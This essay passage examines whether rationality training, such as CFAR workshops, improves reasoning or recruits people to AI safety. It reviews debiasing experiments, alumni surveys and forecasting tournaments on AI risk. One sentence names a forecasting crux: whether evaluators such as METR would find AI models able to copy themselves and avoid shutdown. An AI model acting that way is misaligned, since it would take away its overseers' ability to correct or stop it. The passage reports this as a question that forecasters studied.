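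The former colleague who wrote in 2025 had felt the same tension while on the staff. By this account, circling made up about a quarter of the program, and the workshops were much less formal than most job interviews. Staff and participants assessed each other, and to some extent the staff also introduced participants to the community's culture. It could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, that the person was not good enough. The colleague thought the staff had handled this well overall and knew of nobody they had exploited or treated badly. Most participants had a good experience, and those who did not mostly felt they were wasting their time.

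Milchior's account fits this one, since he felt uncomfortable but not mistreated. The two accounts show that open recruitment removes the deception but not the conflict of interest. Applicants knew that MIRI might hire them, and at least one held back an objection because of it. An employer could avoid most of the problem by deciding whom to hire before the workshop, or by keeping the people who teach and lead circles out of hiring decisions. Milchior told Shlegeris that the workshop would have been easier if he had already had an answer from MIRI, but Shlegeris had invited him partly to help decide what that answer would be.

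### The indirect route when most people are already worried

When Salamon and her colleagues began, hardly anyone took AI risk seriously, and teaching people to reason better seemed a way to change that. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). It is hard to argue that people still need special training to recognize the danger.

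Organisations that want researchers no longer need to start with people who have never heard of the problem. Many people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI have probably never changed a plan because of it, and "somewhat concerned" may mean very little. But organisations can invite the small fraction who are concerned enough to do something.

Several programs now recruit openly, with "AI safety" in their names, so applicants know the subject before they apply. *Are we cooked?* (2026) describes a workshop run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and a similar group at MIT for students who had already shown interest by joining reading groups. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes entering the field through the ERA AI Safety Fellowship in Cambridge, then going to a two-day alignment workshop in London, where the bar to attend was higher than expected.

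General training has lost most of its advantage for recruiting. It takes longer than direct programs, reaches people who may never care about AI, and raises suspicion, which direct programs avoid. It might still help people who are already concerned, because they can worry about AI without knowing which research is worth doing or whether a proposed policy would help.

Salamon's description of CFAR's work around the end of 2019 suggests that rationality training could also help people who have begun to take AI risk seriously. She had seen such people become badly disoriented, often more so than people who lose a childhood religion. Some wondered whether they were still allowed to spend time or money on themselves, or whether ordinary moral rules applied when the stakes were so high. Others had accepted one idea that their neighbours thought crazy, and no longer knew how to reject the next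 one. She thought these were all mistakes that people could learn to correct. If she is right, the need for such help may have grown along with public concern about AI.

General training might also correct a weakness of the direct programs. According to *Are we cooked?*, the student workshop works by "surrounding them with other like-minded people". That helps keep people motivated but does little to show them whether the group is wrong. A course that also attracts lawyers, doctors and people who think AI risk is exaggerated would give young researchers practice defending their views to people who don't share them. The organisers could tell everyone in advance that some participants work on AI safety and have come to hear objections.

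## Does general rationality training work?

A workshop that mixes young AI safety researchers with lawyers and doctors will help the researchers only if it improves their thinking. The case for the programs also requires that practice on school uniforms and exam papers make people better judges of AI risk, which resembles neither. Psychologists call this transfer, the use of a trained skill on problems unlike those in the training, and early researchers often failed to find it. As Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) note in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, people usually applied their training to new problems only if it had been as long as a statistics course, or if they knew they were being tested.

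### A small trial in 2012

CFAR began with the best design available, a randomized trial. In the summer of 2012 it decided some admissions to a camp at random, with 15 applicants attending and 17 serving as a control group. Random admission makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them probably comes from the camp. A year later, CFAR saw no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise. Dan Keys reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that the trial found gains in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve one's problems. He adds that a small trial with many questions is likely to produce some gains by chance.

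The trial had too few people to settle much. A trial normally needs a few hundred people in each group to detect a modest rise in happiness, and CFAR had said it did not expect clear answers. CFAR did not write up the full results at the time because the study was so small, and its researcher, Keys, later called that decision a mistake.

One part of the trial came close to testing what the defense depends on. Before the camps, staff interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and graded their epistemic rationality. The grading proved unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR never repeated the interviews.

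### One year after a workshop

For its next study, CFAR dropped the control group to get a larger sample. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people filled in a survey about a week before their workshop. About a year later, 135 of them (69 percent) filled in another. Keys expressed the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores differ. An increase of 0.3 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

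| What the survey measured | Change in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions that help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people pick up a useful technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Success on a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
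| Openness to ideas | 0.06 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |

Participants reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. They were no more likely to say that a friend had recently pointed out something they could improve, and they did not have more conversations about how to become more effective.

The survey also tested four kinds of reasoning error. For three of them, including overconfidence, Keys could not detect the error even before the workshop, so he could not have detected an improvement. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though it is easy to think you need to know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Of the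 people who saw the puzzle before their workshop, 34 percent got it right, compared with 43 percent of those who saw it afterwards. With about 120 people in all, chance could easily explain the difference.

Keys wrote that the study did not focus on participants' "epistemics", or how well they form beliefs. It therefore mainly examined whether people felt and worked better, not whether they reasoned better, which is what the defense is about.

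### What a control group would have added

Keys could only compare people with their earlier selves, and people change for many reasons in a year. He sensibly checked whether ordinary change over time could explain the results. Conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year among people of this age in the general population, far less than the 0.24 he found. Participants who answered the second survey after a longer gap had also improved no more than those who answered sooner, which is hard to explain if they were all steadily improving anyway.

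Keys had less evidence about why people had signed up when they did. A person who books a workshop because life feels stuck will probably feel less stuck a year later, with or without the workshop. He asked his colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. Five replied, and their answers averaged near the middle, but all five stressed that they were guessing.

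The two largest gains in the table are the least trustworthy. Workshops teach people that they should plan for obstacles and get their emotions to work for them, so participants know afterwards which answers sound good. Keys himself put less weight on these results.

Nearly a third of the participants did not answer the second survey. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be about 69 percent of the reported ones. When Keys followed up with people from the last two workshops and raised their response rate to 88 percent, the average effect was the same as in the whole sample, so missing answers probably did not distort the averages much. A few people could still have got worse without changing the averages much. CFAR now advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend or to consult a psychiatrist first, because there is some evidence that workshops, like meditation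 retreats, can trigger episodes.

The study also showed a selection effect, a difference that comes from who attends rather than what they learn. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, CFAR alumni believed more strongly than others that people can change themselves. The people in Keys's study already held this belief strongly before they arrived, and the workshop barely changed it.

In 2016, CFAR tried to measure its effect on the world by asking alumni about their careers. Staff counted those who were on a high-impact path, whose path was much better than their old one, and for whom CFAR had played a significant part in the change. About 18 percent of those surveyed met all three conditions. This counts career changes that staff approved of, and someone can enter a worthwhile career for bad reasons. In the same online discussion, Dan Keys wrote that no definitive measure of rationality exists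 or is likely to exist soon. He treated standard psychological scales mainly as a "sanity check" that the workshop was doing something.

Programs that recruit openly for AI safety have no better evidence that they work. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a post on the EA Forum, examined 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. The programs reject most applicants and have their contact details, so they could follow up those who narrowly missed a place.

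### An hour of training

Psychologists have tested much shorter courses more rigorously. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two experiments in Pittsburgh with money from a research agency of the US intelligence community. They assigned people at random to watch a 30-minute video or play a 60-minute detective game. In the first experiment, both covered the same three biases:

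- confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes
- the bias blind spot, which is thinking oneself less biased than other people
- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better

The video defined the biases, acted them out and suggested remedies. The game also led players to exhibit the biases while searching for a missing neighbour, then showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems.

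In this experiment, 243 people completed the training and 196 took another test eight weeks later. The game reduced bias by 1.68 standard deviations immediately and by 1.11 after eight weeks. The video reduced it by 0.69 immediately and by 0.66 after eight weeks. In the second experiment, which covered three other biases, the game reduced bias by 1.16 after twelve weeks and the video by 1.07.

These effects are much larger than any that CFAR found, but the researchers wrote the tests to measure the biases they were teaching. Everyone received some training, so the evidence that the game works better than the video is stronger than the evidence that either works better than no training. A quiz on the names of biases is a poor test of whether a course reduces them. Just after the training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and telling apart the biases than people who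 had played the game, but in the first experiment they committed them more.

The first experiment also tested whether the training transferred to other types of problem. It included six types that elicit confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. Eight weeks later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught types and by 0.24 on the taught types. They had evidently learned something more general than how to solve the practice problems, although every problem involved the same bias.

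### The racing case

Sellier and colleagues then tested the game at HEC Paris, a business school. In an ordinary class, students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race despite the risk of an expensive engine failure. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures, another shows races without failures, and only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Some students had already played the game and others would play it later, but nobody told them the game was related to the case.

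Racing was the wrong decision, and 58.8 percent of the students who had already played the game chose it, compared with 72.2 percent of those who had not. The gap of 13 percentage points corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation, much smaller than the effects in Pittsburgh. Most trained students still got the answer wrong, but the effect is impressive for a game of 80 to 100 minutes that they had played an average of 18 days earlier.

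The 290 students chose their own sessions, so the trained group may have been better at this to begin with. They scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The gap in decisions to race remained after the researchers adjusted for that score and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, where 50 percent of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86 percent of the untrained. These checks make it less likely that the gap arose because better students played earlier, but the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

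In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not clearly more arguments against it. This suggests that training made them less inclined to defend the attractive option, but not much better at finding what was wrong with it.

### Forecasting and teaching in schools

The Good Judgment Project tested training with the defenders' own measure, the Brier score. In a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues asked volunteers to predict world events, and gave a randomly chosen group less than an hour of training in probability. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to about 0.18 or 0.19. The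 gain is small, but the evidence for it is good, because the forecasts were scored against what happened and the questions covered many countries and subjects.

Teaching critical thinking in schools and universities also helps somewhat. Abrami and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in a 2015 meta-analysis and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations on standardised tests.

Experiments on debiasing students are no longer scarce, but tests of whether the improvement lasts or generalises are much rarer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Another systematic review started from 52 studies of bias training. Only 12 had properly tested whether the benefit lasted at least two weeks, and only one had properly tested transfer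 to different tasks.

Recent results are mixed. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) describes lessons that taught high-school students to avoid causal illusions, in which people see a cause where there is only coincidence. The lessons still had an effect six months later on a task with a different set-up and content, though it too asked students to judge whether one thing caused another. In a 2025 experiment with most of one European country's national risk analysts, a single training session reduced confirmation bias in both the analysts and students.

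Other researchers have found no effect. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), a four-and-a-half-minute video failed to reduce the "easiness effect", people's tendency to trust scientific claims more when the explanation is simple. The researchers had closely followed methods that worked for other biases. They suspected that the video was too short or that people watching at home had not paid attention. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (2025) describes the evidence on debiasing training as "contradictory", but cites several studies in which it worked.

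### What teachers and participants say

CFAR's early publicity encouraged high hopes. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, its advertisement for the 2012 camps, quoted a participant from the previous summer: "if you're looking for superpowers, this is the place to start." In a later, more careful announcement, *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, CFAR warned that nobody had yet done rigorous long-term studies of its material, but said alumni tended to report getting a lot of value from it.

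Anna Salamon later wrote in *Comment reply* that CFAR "got less far" than one might have hoped in developing an art of rationality that helps people make progress on hard problems such as AI risk. Staff had kept or dropped classes largely according to whether they found them convincing and whether students liked them and seemed changed by them. They had done too little to check whether the classes helped anyone solve problems in the outside world. Salamon had spent eight years building the program and had reason to judge it kindly, so her disappointment deserves more weight than an outsider's. She still thought the workshops had given many people real value.

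Scott Alexander reported a similar feeling across the wider community in *The Craft And The Codex* (2018). He wrote that AI alignment was becoming a scientific field and effective altruism had grown large and rich, but the art of rationality, where people felt they had made the least progress, was still "a couple of people writing blog posts". He compared it to fencing, which takes a little theory and thousands of repetitions, and suggested that arguing about hard public controversies might serve as the practice. If he is right, four and a half days is long enough to learn some theory but little else. His account is also a problem for the defense, since AI safety had apparently grown without much progress in the skill that was supposed to lead people to it.

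Many participants valued the people they met most. One said that most of the benefit of a January workshop came from meeting the instructors and other students, and that a single five-minute conversation had changed their attitude to nutrition and exercise. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon lists friendship first among her favourite things about the workshops, and says many guests told her they had made their first new friends since college there. She sees this as more than a side benefit because she thinks real friends can change how a person thinks. Friends can do that, but they can also pass on their mistakes. A commenter on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* found CFAR's earlier events very helpful, but also "not infrequently damaging to epistemics for group-related reasons".

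Other alumni credit the teaching itself with lasting changes, as Evan Chen did after SPARC. They know more about their own lives than a survey can capture, but they cannot know what they would have learned without the camp. A habit such as guarding one's time is also quite different from judging a disputed argument well. In 2025, Salamon was still asking readers what data CFAR should collect to measure its effect.

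### The distance to AI risk

None of these experiments included questions about AI. The racing case contained all the necessary data and had a right answer, whereas people judging AI risk have to decide which evidence matters. People judging AI risk also lack the quick feedback that the tournament's forecasters got.

The business students who had played the game were less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose. If the same thing happened with AI, people who were sure of catastrophe and people who were sure of safety would both become less sure. That would improve the judgment of anyone who had been overconfident, but neither group would learn which of them had been closer to the truth.

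The experiments best support the second step of the defense, that training makes reasoning errors less common. They show this only for particular errors, on problems fairly similar to those used in training, and for a few months. But Salamon and other defenders worried about scope insensitivity, the dismissal of ideas that sound absurd, and beliefs that don't affect a person's plans. Neither the Pittsburgh and Paris experiments nor CFAR's own studies measured these. The third step, that better reasoners will judge the case for AI risk correctly, remains untested.

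## Do careful reasoners come to agree about AI risk?

Researchers have asked superforecasters how dangerous they think AI is. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually well, mostly over periods of up to two years. If good reasoning leads to concern about AI, they should tend to be concerned, at least once they have heard the arguments.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats to humanity. They worked in teams over four stages and wrote out the reasons for their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good arguments.

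Rewarding accuracy was harder because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. For distant questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the actual forecasts. This rewards people for knowing what others think, which may or may not correlate with accuracy.

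Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
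| Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

These figures count against the simplest version of the defense, because the people with the best record of judgment thought extinction by 2100 was about one-eighth as likely as the AI experts did.

The superforecasters still took the risk seriously. A 0.38 percent chance of killing eight billion people means about 30 million expected deaths, and it was five times their figure for extinction through nuclear war. When the institute asked how to divide another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. A defender of teaching rationality could argue that this is enough agreement, because a person can decide to work on AI safety whether they put the risk at 0.38 percent or 3 percent. But participants were choosing only among threats to humanity, and someone who believes the smaller figure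 might sensibly prefer to work on something else altogether.

The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Several participants gave practical reasons in the comments. One had been on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and had often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that argument in general cannot bring people to agree about AI, though it is stronger evidence that months of written exchanges between strangers will not do so.

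The two groups also differed in ways other than forecasting skill. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world are already unusually open to strange ideas. Another named a few forecasters with outstanding recent results, including a group called Samotsvety, whose estimates of AI risk were higher than the average superforecaster's, but admitted that such a short list proves little.

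Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). But superforecasters scored well by predicting one another's forecasts, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so their scores may reflect how well they know one another more than how good their judgment is.

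### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. Eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, forecast and argued for eight weeks, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists suggested the concerned participants.

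The participants' task resembled the Double Crux exercise that CFAR teaches. They looked for questions, most of which would be answered by 2030, that would change people's minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among sceptics. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

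Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both sides also expected powerful AI, putting the chance that it would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 percent.

One of the best cruxes the researchers found was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Double Crux works best when a disagreement depends on one or two things that people can check. This one seems to depend on a great many things, or on something that no event before 2030 will reveal.

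Much of the gap came from different starting points. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. Neither habit is a plain error that a workshop could correct.

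The two sides came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or in human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. They still differed greatly about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. One sceptic thought that, for the sceptics, a 1 percent risk was a high risk.

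### Which side events have favoured

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcomes of four questions about AI progress. Three concerned scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad.

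| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Jacob Steinhardt, one of SPARC's organisers, saw the same pattern in a forecasting experiment between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

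The same thing has happened since. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. AI researchers made large mistakes too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

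The speed of AI progress has so far been closer to what the concerned forecasters expected. The more cautious forecasters can point to the economy, where AI has so far had little effect on GDP and employment, as most people expected. Events have settled almost nothing about the danger itself. Even the AI experts of 2022 put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35 percent, so both groups expected that none would have happened by now.

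Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. More important for the defense, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks. If better judgment led people towards either worry or scepticism about AI, the more accurate forecasters should have leaned that way. But most participants were fairly skilled (a sample of the educated public scored far below the typical participant), and a correlation is hard to see when people differ so little.

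### What forecasters think now

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out a mistake in one of the panel's first headline results: panelists had predicted what share of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, but the institute had presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress. The institute then revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

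The panel's later results contain the clearest case of careful reasoners coming to agree. Panelists rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. In the nine months to spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap by about half. Both groups now give an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters moved further, probably because AI had surprised them more. Argument in 2022 had done little to bring the two groups closer.

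Superforecasters also now expect serious AI accidents. In May and June 2026, their median chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. But this doesn't show that the groups agree about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives only experts' medians for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, which are 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. It has no superforecaster figure to compare with their 2022 estimate of 2.13 percent.

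Without any assumption about speed, the experts' median was 5 percent by 2100. This is less than half the figure AI experts gave in 2022, but it does not necessarily mean that experts have become less worried, because the two groups were made up of different people. The panel includes economists and industry leaders, while the earlier tournament drew heavily on effective altruists. The choice of experts can affect the estimate as much as how well they reason.

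AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin well within chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 four leading models together estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100, compared with human experts' 2 and 5 percent. The models learned from what people have written about AI risk, and their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, so defenders of the indirect route can take only limited support from these forecasts. Among people, at least, accuracy on short-term questions has so far revealed little about whose long-term forecasts are right.

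### Why correct reasoning need not bring agreement

Two people can revise their beliefs perfectly and still end up further apart. The strength of evidence for a claim is its likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds on the claim by this ratio.

Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe a 1 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, and both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of catastrophe. The first person's odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5 percent. The second person's rise from 30:70 to 150:70, or about 68 percent. The gap has grown from 29 percentage points to 63, although neither has made a mistake.

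More evidence does bring them together eventually. The table assumes that each new piece is as strong as the first and independent of the others.

| Pieces of evidence | Started at 1% | Started at 30% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| 1 | 5% | 68% | 63 |
| 2 | 20% | 91% | 71 |
| 3 | 56% | 98% | 42 |
| 4 | 86% | 99.6% | 13 |

A debate may supply only one piece of new evidence, or none, because arguments that both people have already considered don't count. Even if everyone reasoned well, their views could be unchanged after a four-month tournament or eight weeks of video calls.

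In practice people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. A mathematician may see an AI's Olympiad gold as a sign that machines will soon outthink people, while a sceptic replies that solving equations has no bearing on whether a machine would want to harm anyone. For the sceptic the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the medal barely changes their estimate of the risk. Superforecasters in 2022 did think that capability mattered. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, which was still below the 2 percent that AI experts gave without that assumption.

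Some starting points are still better than others. Anyone who assumed that AI would improve slowly has had reason to revise that assumption, and the panel's superforecasters apparently did. But a teacher cannot use a student's estimate of AI risk to judge how well the student reasons or whether the lessons worked.

### What concerned alumni prove

Some alumni of rationality programs went on to work on AI safety, including people who helped found the Future of Life Institute. Defenders can cite them as evidence, but these programs attract people who were likely to become concerned anyway. The same difficulty arises in the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about the field may cause worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

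An invented example shows how to separate a workshop's effect from the effect of who applies. A workshop accepts 200 applicants, none of whom works on AI safety yet. Half attend, and the other half stay home because of the dates or the price. Two years later, 20 of the 100 attendees work on AI safety, but so do 15 of the 100 who stayed home, who had read the same blogs and had many of the same friends. The workshop therefore seems to account for at most five of the attendees' 20 careers. Comparing the attendees with the general public, where the share is close to zero, would make it seem responsible for nearly all 20.

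Even five may be too many, since people who stay at home may have been less keen to begin with. Suppose the application form had asked about career plans.

| Number out of 100 | Attended | Accepted but stayed at home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to work on AI safety when they applied | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Worked on AI safety two years later | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Increase | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Most of the apparent effect was there before anyone arrived. A difference of five in groups this small could also be due to chance. A study would need roughly 900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, which in total is nearly as many people as attended CFAR's multi-day programs in eight years.

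A real difference would not prove the defense right either, unless better reasoning had caused it. A workshop also provides friends, job contacts and several evenings of conversation with people who work on AI, and any of these could change participants' views.

### The alumnus who went into capabilities

Training can also steer people toward AI capabilities, the work of making AI systems more powerful, rather than safety. In a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, an alumnus wrote that attending CFAR ten years earlier "was what finally got me to take action" and begin studying how to contribute to capabilities. The alumnus had enjoyed the experience but now considered that result "a first-order bad thing", and did not know whether anything done since had come close to making up for it.

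The alumnus concluded more generally that most ways of making people more effective end up mainly strengthening the AI researchers who worry least about disaster. The alumnus found it hard to see a remedy, because CFAR had already been trying to get people to think about consequences.

This is one person's memory of a decision made a decade ago, and it cannot show how common such cases are, but a list of successful alumni would leave them out. By this account, the workshop made the person more willing to act without improving their judgment of what to act on, and the defense depends on that judgment improving. The defense would become impossible to test if a defender replied that the alumnus's reasoning did eventually lead to concern, because any unconcerned alumnus could then count as someone who had not finished thinking.

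### The data that would settle it

A program could test the defense directly. Before admission, it would ask all applicants to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and to forecast several dozen other questions that will have answers within two years. It would then randomly assign accepted applicants to three groups. The first would attend the workshop, the second would attend a retreat of the same length with similar people but no classes on reasoning, and the third would stay home. Two years later, everyone would answer again.

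If the workshop group's forecasts improved most, and the people who improved most also became more concerned about AI, that would support the claim that better reasoning leads to concern about AI risk. If concern rose equally at the workshop and the retreat, the more likely cause would be the people participants spent time with. If forecasts improved but views of AI stayed the same or moved in different directions, better reasoning would not be enough by itself to lead people to concern about AI risk. The study should also record who went into AI capabilities work.

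No rationality program appears to have published anything like this. CFAR's 2012 lottery was far too small, and its later survey had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured people's beliefs about AI before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. But the audience heard arguments about AI and received no training in reasoning, and a before-and-after survey cannot distinguish a lasting change of mind from the temporary effect of a persuasive talk.

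To judge whether CFAR's workshops trigger mania or psychosis, Salamon compared attendees with people who had been due to attend but had not yet done so. A study of whether careful reasoners come to agree about AI risk should include a similar comparison. In the same discussion, a commenter who runs an annual survey of LessWrong readers offered to put CFAR's questions to other groups as well, as controls. The commenter gave tests of calibration and common fallacies as examples, which would cover the reasoning half of the study, but someone would still have to add a question about AI.

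## How a recruiting aim changes what is taught

Without a study of that kind, CFAR's teachers had to judge their classes by what they saw at the workshops and soon afterwards. Anna Salamon came to believe that judging classes this way, combined with her wish to bring people into AI safety, slowly shifted the teaching towards persuasion. She made this argument in June 2022 in *Comment reply*, which began as an answer to a reader who asked what problem CFAR shared with the self-help movements since the 1960s.

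Salamon's account of how the curriculum took shape is the most detailed anyone inside CFAR has given. She calls it "personal guesswork". She left out most of the hedges she thought it needed, didn't consult most of her former colleagues, and wrote mainly about her own part in events. Her admissions deserve some trust because they go against her own interest, but people can also misremember their motives as worse than they were.

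### Quick signs and slow ones

Put in order, her explanation runs as follows:

1. Teachers set out to improve people's thinking, and also hope that some of those people will work on AI safety.
2. Whether a class helps anyone do better research takes years to show, and even then the class is hard to separate from other causes.
3. Whether a class makes people keen on AI safety careers, impressed by the staff or ready to defer to MIRI shows within days.
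4. Teachers repeat and polish the classes that seem to work, and the quick signs are nearly all they have to go on.
5. After a few years they are teaching whatever persuades best, although nobody ever decided to put persuasion ahead of thinking.

Salamon adds that checking a technique against real problems is slow and unpredictable, and does little to make a class exciting. An instructor who cares about both will gradually favor excitement. If several instructors are developing classes, participants and colleagues will pay more attention to the ones who skip the checks. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed as a safeguard that teachers of rationality should also do something difficult outside teaching, and that nobody should respect them more for teaching than for that other work. CFAR instead relied mostly on full-time staff.

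She had hoped that participants' own goals, such as better careers, better relationships or more confidence in public speaking, would provide the missing checks. But she found that for most of these goals, the first signs of progress come from influencing other people or oneself. An employee learns that the boss is impressed long before learning whether the work was sound. Mathematics, programming and woodwork are better tests, because a faulty proof or table leg fails no matter how persuasive its maker is.

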